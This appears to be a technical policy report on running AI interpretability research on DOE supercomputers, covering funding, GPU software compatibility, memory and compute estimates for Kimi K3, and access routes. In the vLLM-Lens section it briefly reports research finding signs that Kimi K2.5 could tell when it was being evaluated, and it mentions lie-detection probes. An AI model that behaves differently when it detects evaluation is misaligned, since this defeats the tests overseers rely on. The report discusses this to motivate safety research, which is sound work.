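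Even if DOE spent all $265 million from that law on these awards, about $350 million must have come from existing budgets. For comparison, the Office of Science gets around $8 billion a year. The loss to other research is probably smaller than $350 million, since some of the money paid for work the office was already funding. The use of the laboratories' own funds is more worrying for anyone with an unusual idea, such as a study of AI models, because they would naturally look to those funds for support.

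Bill Foster's complaint about a "Genesis tax" on DOE's other programmes was therefore at least plausible. In a November 2026 interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. To settle the matter, DOE would need to show which programmes the money came from and what they would otherwise have done with it. The critics are right if a laboratory turned down a chemist to pay for an AI agent, but nobody lost anything if it only relabelled a fusion project.

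Other critics worry more about the rest of the government. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, said that Genesis should not replace the work of other research agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. His warning is fair even if Gil is right about his own department, because Genesis mostly supports research that can use AI. IFP, which broadly supports the programme, pointed out that some fields still lack the data or instruments to benefit from it.

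New money from Congress would ease the conflict. The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, which would have supported Genesis and helped build new AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected this, according to Wilkinson. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. In early December, DOE was still running on 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December.

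Gil told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He also wants it established in law, since a later president could cancel the executive order. In June he said that Congress needed to pass a bipartisan law to establish the mission, and that he was discussing this with members of both chambers, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In November he was still urging Congress to make the programme "their own". A law could also add the study of AI models to the programme's purposes, which the executive order limits to applying AI.

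## What CUDA compatibility would change for interpretability software

Lux, the only new machine publicly known to be running, has AMD GPUs, and Discovery will have them too. Neither can run a program written for CUDA until someone translates it. Equinox, Solstice and Doudna should have NVIDIA GPUs, which run CUDA directly. But many interpretability experiments use CUDA only through code that other people wrote.

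An interpretability library is at the top of that code and provides the hooks. It calls PyTorch, which calls specialised routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. If the model takes up several GPUs, another library moves numbers between them. Each chip company has its own version of the lower layers. ALCF's *AI Frameworks on Aurora and Sunspot* (2024) lists the main Intel equivalents.

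| Job | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the GPU in PyTorch code | cuda | cuda | xpu |
| Matrix arithmetic | cuBLAS | hipBLAS | oneMKL |
| Neural-network operations | cuDNN | MIOpen | oneDNN |
| Communication between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL | oneCCL |

### Interpretability libraries

Most of the top layer is ordinary Python that works with any company's GPUs. One example is TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda wrote after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated by how few open-source tools existed for studying a model's internals. It can load more than 9,000 open models and lets a researcher copy, change or remove any activation while the model runs. The researcher chooses the hardware with one setting when loading the model. The project's introductory example runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, without a GPU.

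SAELens, which trains and analyses sparse autoencoders, and NNsight, the library behind the NDIF service, also rely on PyTorch for GPU work. So does circuit-tracer, which works out how features influenced each other while a model processed a particular prompt and draws the result as a graph. Its tutorial runs on Google Colab's free GPUs, which have 15 GB of memory. The largest model it supports has 27 billion parameters. CUDA compatibility would not raise that limit, because each model needs its own trained set of features before circuit-tracer can analyse it.

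The introductions to TransformerLens and circuit-tracer don't mention AMD or Intel GPUs, so a user on Lux may be the first to find a problem. The risk seems small for common models, because AMD says it regularly tests more than 200 standard models from Hugging Face, the library TransformerLens now uses to load models.

*Group-SAE* (2024) also provides direct evidence that this kind of research works on AMD hardware. It trained all its sparse autoencoders on eight MI250X GPUs, the type in Frontier, and ran most of its evaluations on them too. Two Frontier nodes contain eight of these GPUs.

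### PyTorch on AMD and Intel GPUs

PyTorch's developers have already done most of the translation for AMD by converting its CUDA code to AMD's HIP language. They keep the old names, so code that selects a "cuda" device on Frontier runs on an AMD GPU, and selecting "rocm" produces an error. According to PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021, last updated August 2026), existing code needs very few changes, if any.

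Installation is also fairly simple. OLCF's *PyTorch on Frontier* has users load a few software modules, create a Python environment and install a ready-made package with one command. It currently recommends PyTorch 2.10 with ROCm 7.1.1. Packages older than PyTorch 2.1, which was released in 2023, are less likely to work, so repeating an old interpretability experiment with its original software could take more effort than starting a new one.

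Some differences could affect results without causing an obvious failure. On AMD GPUs, PyTorch turns off certain checks inside GPU routines by default because they slow programs down. On an NVIDIA GPU, such a check might stop a program that tries to look up a token outside the model's vocabulary. Without it, the program could continue with meaningless numbers. According to PyTorch, AMD's MI300 also gives slightly different results from NVIDIA GPUs in one reduced-precision format. This is usually harmless, but in a sparse autoencoder a tiny difference near zero can switch a feature on or off.

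Intel's GPUs require more changes. Their device name in PyTorch is "xpu", so a program that sends its model to "cuda" fails on Aurora. Replacing the name is easy in a researcher's own code but more tedious in a library whose code depends on NVIDIA GPUs in dozens of places. ALCF provides PyTorch as a module on Aurora, and PyTorch offers stable packages for Intel GPUs on other machines.

### Attention, quantisation and Triton

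Programmers sometimes write GPU routines by hand because PyTorch's general ones are too slow or use too much memory. CUDA compatibility makes the most difference for these handwritten routines.

FlashAttention is the best-known example. In a language model, attention lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens. The simplest method of calculating it involves storing a table with a row and a column for every token, or 100 million entries for a text of 10,000 tokens. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the GPU's fastest memory and never stores the whole table.

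FlashAttention-2 runs on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, with a choice of two implementations for AMD, according to the flash-attn package page. Frontier's users have to compile the package themselves, but OLCF gives the commands, and PyTorch has a version of FlashAttention built in.

FlashAttention-4 works only on NVIDIA GPUs. Dao-AILab's *FlashAttention-4 (CuTeDSL)* describes it as an implementation for the company's Hopper and Blackwell generations, and its design depends closely on those chips. *FlashAttention-4* explains that between the H100 and the B200, NVIDIA more than doubled the speed of 16-bit matrix arithmetic, from 1 to 2.25 petaflops, but left the number of units that calculate exponentials unchanged. Attention needs both operations, so the programmers had to organise the work around the exponentials, which had not become faster. AMD's chips have a different balance between the speeds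 of the two operations.

None of the five main machines now running at the three centres can use FlashAttention-4. Frontier, Lux and Aurora don't have NVIDIA GPUs. Polaris and Perlmutter have A100s, which run CUDA but are a generation too old, so CUDA compatibility doesn't guarantee that a machine can run the newest CUDA software.

Researchers without FlashAttention-4 can still calculate attention, but more slowly. FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for customised forms of attention, already had a routine written in the GPU language Triton. On tasks limited by arithmetic, FlashAttention-4 is 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as that routine, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. If attention takes a fifth of a program's running time with FlashAttention-4, switching to a routine that takes 3.2 times as long lengthens the whole run by 44%. For short texts, attention usually takes a smaller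 share of the time, so the slowdown is smaller. A researcher who wants to see which tokens a model attends to can't use FlashAttention for that anyway, because it never stores the table of attention weights.

The bitsandbytes library shows that low-level software can support every major GPU maker. It quantises models, which means storing their parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. This needs special GPU routines, because ordinary ones can't read the compressed numbers. The library's *Installation Guide* lists ready-made packages for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, all installed with the same command. The AMD packages cover the chips in Frontier and Lux.

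That support is recent. Around version 0.47, the library's page on PyPI, Python's package index, listed support for AMD and Intel GPUs as "in development". By version 0.50, it listed the main features as supported on AMD's data-centre GPUs and on the Intel series that Aurora uses. A description of what fails on AMD can therefore go out of date within a few releases.

Triton is a Python-like language whose compiler produces instructions for different GPUs, which lets programmers avoid writing each routine several times. One of FlashAttention's two AMD versions uses it, as do some programs that train sparse autoencoders. But a routine that runs on every GPU may be well tuned for only one, and the compiler also has faults. In December 2025, ALCF staff recorded that Triton could not detect Aurora's GPUs under a particular setting. They closed the issue nine months later.

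### Communication between GPUs

Faults become more common when a model takes up several GPUs. On AMD, PyTorch accepts the NVIDIA name "nccl" for its communication library and uses AMD's RCCL instead, so the code again looks the same. But on Frontier, users have to compile a plugin that connects RCCL to the network to get the best speed between nodes. They also have to change a setting to avoid a possible deadlock, in which parts of the program wait for each other forever.

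OLCF also warns users about torchrun, the standard tool for starting a PyTorch program on many GPUs. In early tests on Frontier, a script that normally took about 10 seconds took up to 10 minutes. Torchrun had placed several processes on the same processor core, so they were competing for it.

NVIDIA GPUs would not have prevented that problem, because it concerns the CPUs. HPE's network is another partial cause, and CUDA doesn't remove it. Perlmutter and Polaris have NVIDIA GPUs and use the same family of network.

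Intel's software is less mature. PyTorch had no built-in way to train a model across Intel GPUs until version 2.8. ALCF's *Open Issues*, a public list of faults on Aurora, still included these in October 2026:

- PyTorch can hang when it splits a model between GPUs in two ways at once. A setting prevents this but lowers the training speed by about 11%.
- A program written for several GPUs can hang when it runs on only one.
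- Gathering data from several GPUs and then clearing PyTorch's memory cache leaks GPU memory.
- The scheduler in vLLM, a popular engine for running language models quickly, can fail.

The memory leak could easily affect an interpretability researcher, who may have to gather one layer's activations from several GPUs thousands of times. ALCF fixes such problems, but at very different speeds. It closed an issue about crashes in large PyTorch jobs within a week, but took seven months to close one about failing attention tests in vLLM.

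A long list of faults doesn't prove Aurora is less reliable than an NVIDIA machine, because ALCF may be more open about its problems than other centres. Still, AMD is a better choice than Intel for an interpretability researcher who can choose between them. For an experiment on one GPU, the difference between AMD and NVIDIA is now small.

### Arm processors

In every node, an ordinary processor runs Python and sends work to the GPUs. Frontier, Lux, Aurora, Polaris and Perlmutter all use x86 processors, the standard type from AMD and Intel. NVIDIA's Grace and Vera processors use a different instruction set, Arm. Doudna and Solstice will have Vera processors, so both will be Arm machines.

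A library written purely in Python runs on either type of CPU, but one with compiled parts needs a separate version for each. Some developers publish ready-made packages only for x86. On the other type, the installer tries to compile the code, which may fail if a compiler or another library is missing. As a result, an old tool could be easier to install on Lux than on Doudna, even though Lux's GPU is unfamiliar.

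This problem is also shrinking. vLLM's *Installation* lists support for Arm processors and for AMD and Intel GPUs, and bitsandbytes has packages for Arm servers with NVIDIA GPUs. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, already combines Grace processors with Hopper GPUs, and Isambard's *Distributed inference* explains how to install vLLM and PyTorch there from ready-made packages. Users run the installer on a GPU node so that it installs the CUDA versions. Otherwise they could get a version of PyTorch that doesn't use the GPU, and might only notice because their experiment runs slowly.

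NERSC has a chance to find such problems before Doudna opens. Its test system, Cech, arrived in January 2026 with 72 Grace processors and 144 Blackwell GPUs. Staff are using it to develop and test Doudna's software (Ball, 2026, *Berkeley Lab Takes Major Step Toward Doudna*). Ordinary users had no immediate access, so less common research libraries may not be tested until NERSC's 11,000 users move to the full machine.

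### Fast engines and models spread over several servers

Even on NVIDIA GPUs, researchers often have to choose between speed and access to activations. vLLM is fast partly because it combines tokens from many requests into one pass through the model. It returns text, and normally offers no convenient way to read or change the activations that produced it.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) ran its experiments on H100s and used vLLM to generate text. It had to switch to the slower Hugging Face library to steer the model by changing its activations, even though CUDA was available throughout.

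*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin published in April 2026, narrows the gap by adding PyTorch hooks inside vLLM and tracking which tokens belong to which request. It can therefore steer one user's text without affecting another's in the same pass. When vLLM splits each layer between GPUs, each GPU ends up with a copy of the layer's final output, so the plugin records activations from only one.

The plugin's developers compared it with other tools by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and recording one layer's activations. It was 8 times as fast as the Hugging Face library, 11 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was only about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording.

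These figures probably overstate the plugin's advantage, since its developers ran the comparison on Isambard, the cluster they had tuned it for, and mostly used the other tools' default settings. A newer version of NNsight matched the plugin's speed on one GPU in a provisional test, but was still 1.9 times slower on four. Even if the real advantage is half as large, a researcher would gain more speed from changing software than from having FlashAttention-4.

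The plugin also works on models spread over several servers. Its developers found that other interpretability tools did not support the largest open models, could not run across servers or were prohibitively slow. Being able to study large models matters for safety because some behaviour appears only in them. The developers cite work by Read and colleagues, who found signs that Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, could tell when it was being evaluated, but found no such signs in smaller models.

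With the plugin, testing three lie-detection probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on 371 samples took under four and a half minutes for Kimi K2.5 on four nodes with four H100s each. Testing took about two minutes for a 27-billion-parameter model on two GPUs.

vLLM-Lens currently handles only the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, so someone who studies individual attention heads still needs another tool. When it came out, it also worked with just one version of vLLM. Its developers reported tests only on NVIDIA hardware, and whether it works on Lux is an open question, although vLLM itself supports AMD.

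### What researchers did with Perlmutter and Polaris

Perlmutter and Polaris have had thousands of NVIDIA GPUs, which support CUDA, for several years. If a lack of CUDA were the main thing keeping interpretability researchers away from DOE's computers, we would expect them to have used these two heavily.

Published interpretability work on large models that credits either machine is hard to find. Researchers name many other places:

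- *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran on Trillium, a shared Canadian supercomputer with H100s.
- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used George Mason University's computers.
- *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) used those of the University of Michigan.
- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ran on Jetstream2, a public research cloud at Indiana University that NSF pays for.
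- *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) used rented machines from Google.

A handful of papers is weak evidence, and many others don't name the computer they used, so some work on DOE machines may have gone unnoticed. But the Jetstream2 study shows that some interpretability researchers apply for public computing time, and the researchers who used Trillium were willing to work on a supercomputer even though their main language model was the small GPT-2.

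The small memory of the two DOE machines could also explain the absence of published work. A Polaris node has 160 GB of GPU memory, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has to be split across several nodes, and until recently few interpretability tools supported that. For such models, the absence is weak evidence about CUDA either way.

GPU memory can't be why researchers ran small models elsewhere, since the Google machines used in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* had the same 40 GB A100 as Polaris. Nearly all of that project's experiments took 60 to 80 GPU-hours in total, or 15 to 20 node-hours on Polaris. At Sarı's median price of $1.94 per GPU-hour, they would cost between $116 and $155, too little for most people to write an application to a national laboratory.

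Other small projects need even less. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) ran every experiment on a single GPU. It used 80 GB A100s mainly because they were available, and much smaller GPUs would probably be enough, according to the paper.

For research on small models, a lack of CUDA was probably not the main obstacle, since CUDA was available and apparently attracted few researchers. More likely, researchers had little need of a supercomputer and found other computers easier to get. The comparison can't show how much the queues or the rules on who may apply contributed.

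### The cost of porting, and coding agents

To run an experiment with hooks on one AMD GPU, researchers mostly need to install a different package. That might take an afternoon, plus time to check the results. Moving to Aurora could take days if a library assumes NVIDIA GPUs, and rewriting a hand-tuned CUDA routine could take an expert weeks. These are rough guesses, because nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to port interpretability tools. Researchers with funded projects may get free help from AMD, which has invited them to bring it their models and offers to identify the work that is ready for Lux.

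AI coding agents should make much of this work easier. They are good at tedious, well-defined jobs such as changing "cuda" to "xpu" throughout a library or compiling FlashAttention from OLCF's instructions. The evidence from interpretability work is thin and mixed. *vLLM-Lens* reports that agents could add new hooks to the plugin fairly easily, but struggled to reason about the internals of vLLM, which has a poorly documented plugin system. Agents have improved since April, so this probably understates what they can do now.

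Checking a port is harder than writing it, because wrong activations look like right ones. A researcher, or an agent, could run the same thousand prompts on an NVIDIA GPU and an AMD one and compare the activations layer by layer. If the activations suddenly diverge at one layer, the fault is probably there. They could then check that the same autoencoder features are active on both GPUs, and that switching one off changes the model's answers in the same way. These checks take very little computing but require access to both kinds of GPU, and a group could rent the NVIDIA one for a few dollars.

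An agent helps less when the fault is in the chip company's own software or the machine's network. It can find a workaround, such as the setting that stops PyTorch hanging on Aurora, but the researcher then loses 11% of the speed until Intel fixes the problem. Even with agents, CUDA keeps an advantage here because far more people use it, so someone else has usually met the fault first.

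## Running the largest open-weight models on these machines

The largest open-weight models now fill a whole server or more, so they have to be split between GPUs, which brings extra software faults. The biggest in wide use is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as the model in the earlier experiment. K3.1 Pro, a November update, is the same size, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists nothing larger among the autumn's releases. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA.

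K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers except one contains 896 small networks, called experts, plus two more that always run. For each token, a router picks 16 of the 896 to run. Processing a token therefore uses only 104 billion parameters, but the GPUs have to hold all 2.8 trillion because the next token may need different experts.

### Fitting K3 into memory

A trillion parameters take 1 TB of memory in an 8-bit format and 2 TB in a 16-bit one. A Lux node has 2.3 TB of GPU memory, so it can hold a trillion-parameter model, such as the one Mistral released in October, in either format. *vLLM-Lens* needed four nodes for Kimi K2.5, which also has a trillion parameters. K3 would take 2.8 TB in 8 bits or 5.6 TB in 16 bits, too much for one Lux node.

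But Moonshot released most of K3 in a 4-bit format, MXFP4. Each group of 32 parameters also shares one 8-bit scale, so the true cost is 4.25 bits per parameter. The routed experts have 2.72 trillion parameters, according to hudabey, in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a user's conversion of the model. They take up:

2.72 × 10¹² × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.45 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.45 TB

Moonshot left the attention layers and some other parts out of the 4-bit format, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains. The model's published dimensions suggest that these parts have about 55 billion parameters, which add 0.11 TB in 16-bit format and bring the total to about 1.56 TB.

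The next table shows how many nodes or racks K3 needs on each machine, assuming 72 GPUs per rack, with 186 GB of memory per Grace Blackwell GPU and 288 GB per Vera Rubin GPU.

| Node or rack | GPU memory | Number needed for K3 | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris node | 0.16 TB | 10 | 0.04 TB |
| Perlmutter node (80 GB GPUs) | 0.32 TB | 5 | 0.04 TB |
| Frontier node | 0.51 TB | 4 | 0.49 TB |
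| Aurora node | 0.77 TB | 3 | 0.75 TB |
| Lux node | 2.3 TB | 1 | 0.75 TB |
| Grace Blackwell rack | 13.4 TB | 1 | 11.8 TB |
| Vera Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 1 | 19.2 TB |

Five Perlmutter nodes would leave too little free memory in practice. The 0.04 TB left over is about 2 GB on each of 20 GPUs, and the software needs some of that. A researcher would probably ask for six or seven nodes.

Besides being larger, the racks move data between GPUs faster than Lux moves it between nodes. NVIDIA links all 72 GPUs in a rack to one another, at 1,800 GB a second per GPU in the Grace Blackwell version. On Lux, according to OLCF, each GPU connects to other nodes at 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second. A researcher whose tools work only with 16-bit parameters could fit K3 into one rack, but on Lux would need three nodes and would have to move data between them over the slower connections.

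Cech, the test system at Berkeley, has the same number of GPUs and processors as two Grace Blackwell racks, so it could hold two 16-bit copies of K3.

SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), which would take at least eight Lux nodes. This makes sense for a company that serves thousands of users and wants the most answers per dollar, but one researcher can accept a less efficient setup. The instructions in AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*, a version converted for the MI350 and MI355 series, start the model on eight GPUs, which is good evidence that K3 can run on one Lux node.

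### Room for activations and gradients

Each of K3's 93 layers outputs a list of 7,168 numbers per token. In a 16-bit format, one list takes 14 KB, and all 93 take 1.3 MB. The memory left on a Lux node could hold every layer's output for about 560,000 tokens, far more than most small experiments need.

Saving activations for later is harder. For a billion tokens, one layer's output takes 14 TB, which fits on a Lux node's own drives. All 93 layers would take 1.3 petabytes, which is 27 times the 50 TB project quota on the file system Lux shares with Frontier.

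The model also needs memory for its record of the text so far, and the amount varies greatly even between models of similar size. By Raschka's figures, a model built on K3 uses 27 KB per token, so a text of a million tokens would need about 28 GB, or more if each GPU keeps its own copy. MiMo-V2.6 Pro, which has a third as many parameters, would need about 360 GB for the same text.

Some interpretability methods also use gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would affect the result. To find out which activations influenced an answer, the program runs the model forwards, keeps the intermediate values, and then works backwards through the layers. K3 produces roughly 60 MB of intermediate values per token, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens would need about 120 GB. A Lux node has enough spare memory for that. For longer texts, the program can discard some values and recalculate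 them when it needs them.

Retraining the whole model takes much more memory. The standard method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 TB for K3, which requires 20 Lux nodes, four Grace Blackwell racks or three Vera Rubin racks. Researchers often train a small add-on instead and leave the original parameters unchanged. An add-on with a billion parameters needs only 16 GB.

Software is likely to be the bigger problem for computing gradients. Fast engines such as vLLM only run a model forwards, so the researcher needs other code to work backwards through the 4-bit parameters. This code could unpack one layer at a time, since a layer's experts take 59 GB in a 16-bit format, but someone has to write and test it for K3's unusual design.

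That design also complicates experiments that change the model's activations, in ways that more memory would not solve. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so a researcher who changes the total at one layer can expect the change to carry forward. Moonshot describes K3's layers as retrieving selected information from earlier parts of the model instead of accumulating it evenly. Later layers could therefore get some information from before the researcher's change and partly undo its effect. Changing the activations may also make the router pick different experts, so a small adjustment could have a sudden, large effect.

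### Number formats, and whether conversion changes the model

A 4-bit number in MXFP4 can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. The GPU multiplies it by the group's scale, which is a power of two. With a scale of 1/32, for example, a parameter of 0.07 becomes 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625, the closest value available.

DOE's chips differ in which formats they can multiply directly:

| GPU | Machines | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
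|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | Polaris, Perlmutter | Yes | No | No |
| AMD MI250X | Frontier | Yes | No | No |
| Intel Max | Aurora | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA GH200 | Tara | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD MI355X | Lux | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Cech, Minerva, Equinox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Doudna, Solstice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A GPU without FP4 can still run K3 if the software unpacks the parameters to 16 bits just before each multiplication. This keeps the memory saving, but the arithmetic runs at the slower 16-bit speed. Unpacking to BF16 doesn't change the parameters, because BF16 can represent every MXFP4 value exactly.

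Moonshot trained K3 to work with activations in an 8-bit format, MXFP8. If an older GPU keeps them in 16 bits, its calculations will be more precise than those used in training, and the results will differ slightly. Software can imitate the 8-bit rounding to avoid this difference.

With older models, interpretability researchers could study the 16-bit original while the public used a compressed copy, and nobody could be sure that findings about one applied to the other. K3 mostly removes this problem because the 4-bit model is the original. Moonshot rounded the parameters during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with the rounded values. There is no public higher-precision version of the experts, and hudabey converted them to another file format just by rearranging the bytes.

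Further conversion does change the model. AMD's version reduces the attention layers from 16 bits to 8, and the activations that enter the experts to 4. It scores 96.36% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 96.82% for Moonshot's release. The test has 1,319 problems, so the difference is six answers and could be chance. AMD's instructions for repeating the test include turning on software emulation of the 4-bit arithmetic, so the score is only indirect evidence about results from the chip's own 4-bit circuits.

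A benchmark score is also a weak test for this purpose, because a converted model could get the same answers by slightly different internal steps, and an autoencoder trained on the original might miss weak features in the copy. Someone studying attention should be especially careful with AMD's version because AMD changed that part. The safest approach is to use Moonshot's release for the study, or at least to repeat the main result on it.

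Groups with less memory may want stronger compression. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* reduces the experts to 2.5 bits per parameter, so K3 fits on a node with eight H200s. NDIF has one such node. A researcher could use this version to look for interesting behaviour and then check the findings on a Lux node with the original parameters.

### Computing time

Groups that train sparse autoencoders on very large models rarely publish their GPU-hours, so the figure for K3 here is a calculated estimate. Running a billion tokens through half the model takes about 10²⁰ operations. A Lux node has a peak FP8 speed of 40 petaflops, but K3 would run well below that because the GPUs must send each token's data to experts on different chips. At a tenth of the peak speed, one node would take about seven hours.

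An autoencoder with 65,536 features for one of K3's layers has about 940 million parameters. Training it on those tokens at 30% of the node's 16-bit speed adds only a quarter of an hour.

OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 was much larger, with 16 million features, and was trained on 40 billion tokens. An autoencoder with as many features for K3 would have 240 billion parameters and need 3.8 TB of memory during training, which would take up two Lux nodes by itself. The table compares the node-hours that three possible projects would need, on the same assumptions, with the 1.75 million node-hours a year reserved on Lux for the Genesis Mission.

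| Project | Running K3 | Training autoencoders | Total node-hours | Share of Genesis hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One middle layer, 65,536 features, 1 billion tokens | 7 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.0004% |
| Ten versions for each of 93 layers, same size | 144 | 243 | 390 | 0.02% |
| One middle layer, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | 290 | 2,670 | 3,000 | 0.17% |

The third project could need much less compute. Only a few features are active for each token, and a program that skips the others when it updates the autoencoder can reduce the training compute by up to about sixfold. Even if the estimates are ten times too low, the project would use less than 2% of the Genesis hours.

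At Sarı's median price for a B200, the second project would cost about $25,000 and the third about $190,000, which are large amounts for a university group. Time on Lux could therefore substantially help groups that want to study K3, and their projects would use very little of the machine's capacity.

Anthropic's method of translating activations into text, which trains two copies of a model, makes fuller use of a supercomputer. Training every parameter of both copies at K3's size would take 89 TB of memory, or 39 Lux nodes. Running those nodes for a week would use about 6,600 node-hours, or 0.4% of the Genesis hours. Few universities could assemble that many suitable GPUs, even for a week.

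### Keeping a model loaded

Once K3 is in memory, small experiments are quick. The GPUs read about 136 GB of active parameters to generate each token, which takes a Lux node at least 2 milliseconds. A 200-token answer therefore takes at least 0.4 seconds, and probably several times longer because the eight GPUs also have to communicate with each other.

Loading the model takes much longer. On Argonne's inference service, the first query to a model that isn't loaded may take 10 to 15 minutes, according to ALCF. At that rate, a researcher who submitted a hundred small changes as separate batch jobs would spend 17 to 25 hours on loading, plus time in the queue.

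Lux offers two ways around this. With Slurm, a user can request an interactive job, load K3 once and work on the node until the time runs out. Four hours on one node uses four node-hours. The Lux guides listed in OLCF's *Contact & Support* also cover node-sharing, so someone with a small model may not have to occupy all eight GPUs. The main drawback of an interactive job is that it ends, so the next day the researcher has to wait for a node and load the model again.

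Kubernetes suits a group that needs the model for weeks. It works from a written description of what should be running, and starts programs until reality matches the description. A team could set up K3 roughly as follows:

1. Package the model engine and an interpretability tool in a container, a bundle that includes all the software they need.
2. Put K3's parameters in persistent storage, which remains when the program stops.
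3. Write a "deployment" that asks for one copy of the program with eight GPUs.
4. Add a "service", a fixed address to which team members can send experiments.

OLCF's Kubernetes guide for Lux covers each of these parts, as well as access through a web browser. It also explains how to check how much of a project's allocation a workload has used, so a loaded model probably uses node-hours even when idle. One node running all year would use 8,760 node-hours, or 0.5% of the Genesis hours. That is a lot for one team that experiments in the afternoons, but little per team if dozens share the model, as they do on NDIF.

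OLCF would have to allow a project to hold a node for that long. There is a precedent on Slate, its older Kubernetes system, where OLCF reserves the GPUs for long-running services and directs batch work to the supercomputers (*Schedule Other Slate Resources*). But Slate offers at most three V100s per node, and OLCF describes its GPU support as experimental. Lux has the first GPUs at Oak Ridge that could serve a model like K3 this way.

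OLCF also plans to move nodes between Slurm and Kubernetes as demand changes. If demand for large training jobs rises, a mostly idle interpretability service would be an obvious candidate for removal.

NERSC has published less about how people will work on Doudna. According to Berkeley Lab, staff are using Cech to test cluster-management software based on Omnia and OpenCHAMI. Omnia, an open-source tool from Dell, can install both Slurm and Kubernetes, so NERSC could offer the same choice as Oak Ridge. Cech's storage has a separate service with guaranteed performance for delay-sensitive work, which might help a researcher who streams activations to disk. In its announcement, Berkeley Lab does not promise users a way to keep a model running permanently.

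### Argonne's inference service

Argonne already keeps models loaded for many users at once. Its service runs on FIRST, software that the laboratory's researchers describe in *FIRST* (2025). FIRST keeps the nodes it obtains "warm" so that people and programs get quick answers. The service has ten nodes on Sophia, a cluster with A100 GPUs. Five hold popular models permanently, and the other five load models on request and unload them after two hours without use.

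The service returns text in response to a conversation or the start of a passage, and a program such as a coding agent can use it in place of a company's model. ALCF lists no function for reading or changing a layer's activations. The closest function, "embeddings", turns a passage into a list of numbers, but it uses separate models for comparing and searching texts (or gene sequences), and the user can't choose a layer or alter anything inside the model. OLCF runs a similar service at Oak Ridge that accepts the same types of request.

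The service could still save interpretability researchers some of the cost of describing autoencoder features. Argonne accepts batches of up to 150,000 requests, enough to describe and grade each of 65,536 features once. In an example from ALCF's documentation, a batch of 100,000 requests took just under eight hours, so a batch covering all 65,536 features might take ten. Only users with an ALCF allocation can submit batches.

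The available models are also getting larger. In August 2026, *ALCF Inference Service* (Salim, 2026) listed Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, but not K3 or any other Chinese model. It also gave the sizes of the two new inference machines. Minerva has eight nodes with eight 180 GB GPUs each, and Tara has 672 nodes with four 96 GB GPUs each. K3 would need two Minerva nodes or five Tara nodes.

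Minerva may already have been handling requests by then, since Salim described how the service connects to Minerva, Sophia and Metis, a machine with SambaNova chips. But ALCF's *AI Inference* still describes Minerva and Tara as future additions. Salim said the service was being expanded for AI agents and Genesis Mission projects, and both mainly need text.

Adding access to activations looks technically feasible because Sophia runs models with vLLM, the engine that vLLM-Lens extends. ALCF invites users to ask about private model deployments, so a research group could request one with vLLM-Lens installed, which would avoid any risk to other users' work.

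A shared version would need limits on how much data it returns. ALCF caps each request at 10 MB. If the same cap applied to results, one reply could hold the outputs of all K3's layers for only seven tokens, or of one layer for about 700 tokens. ALCF would do better to copy NDIF, which returns only the values that a researcher asks to save.

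## Who can get time on the machines

One Lux node can run Kimi K3, but the only ways OLCF has published to get time on Lux are to take part in the Genesis Mission or buy hours in bulk. DOE's older programmes are open to more people and give out far more hours, but only on Frontier, Aurora, Polaris and Perlmutter.

### The routes

| Route | Who can apply | Typical grant | Wait | New machines it reaches |
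|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis project | Teams working on DOE's challenges | Funding, plus computing time | About seven months from the call to a start on Lux | Lux |
| INCITE | Researchers in any country | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Over six months from the deadline | None |
| ALCC | Funded researchers whose work supports DOE's mission | Perhaps 700,000 node-hours | About five months from the deadline | None |
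| Director's discretion (Oak Ridge) | Teams preparing for larger projects | 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier | Apply at any time | None |
| NERSC | Mainly researchers in Office of Science fields | Varies | Main awards once a year, small ones at any time | None yet |
| Laboratory collaboration | Partners the laboratory chooses | By agreement | By agreement | Discovery, for preparing software |
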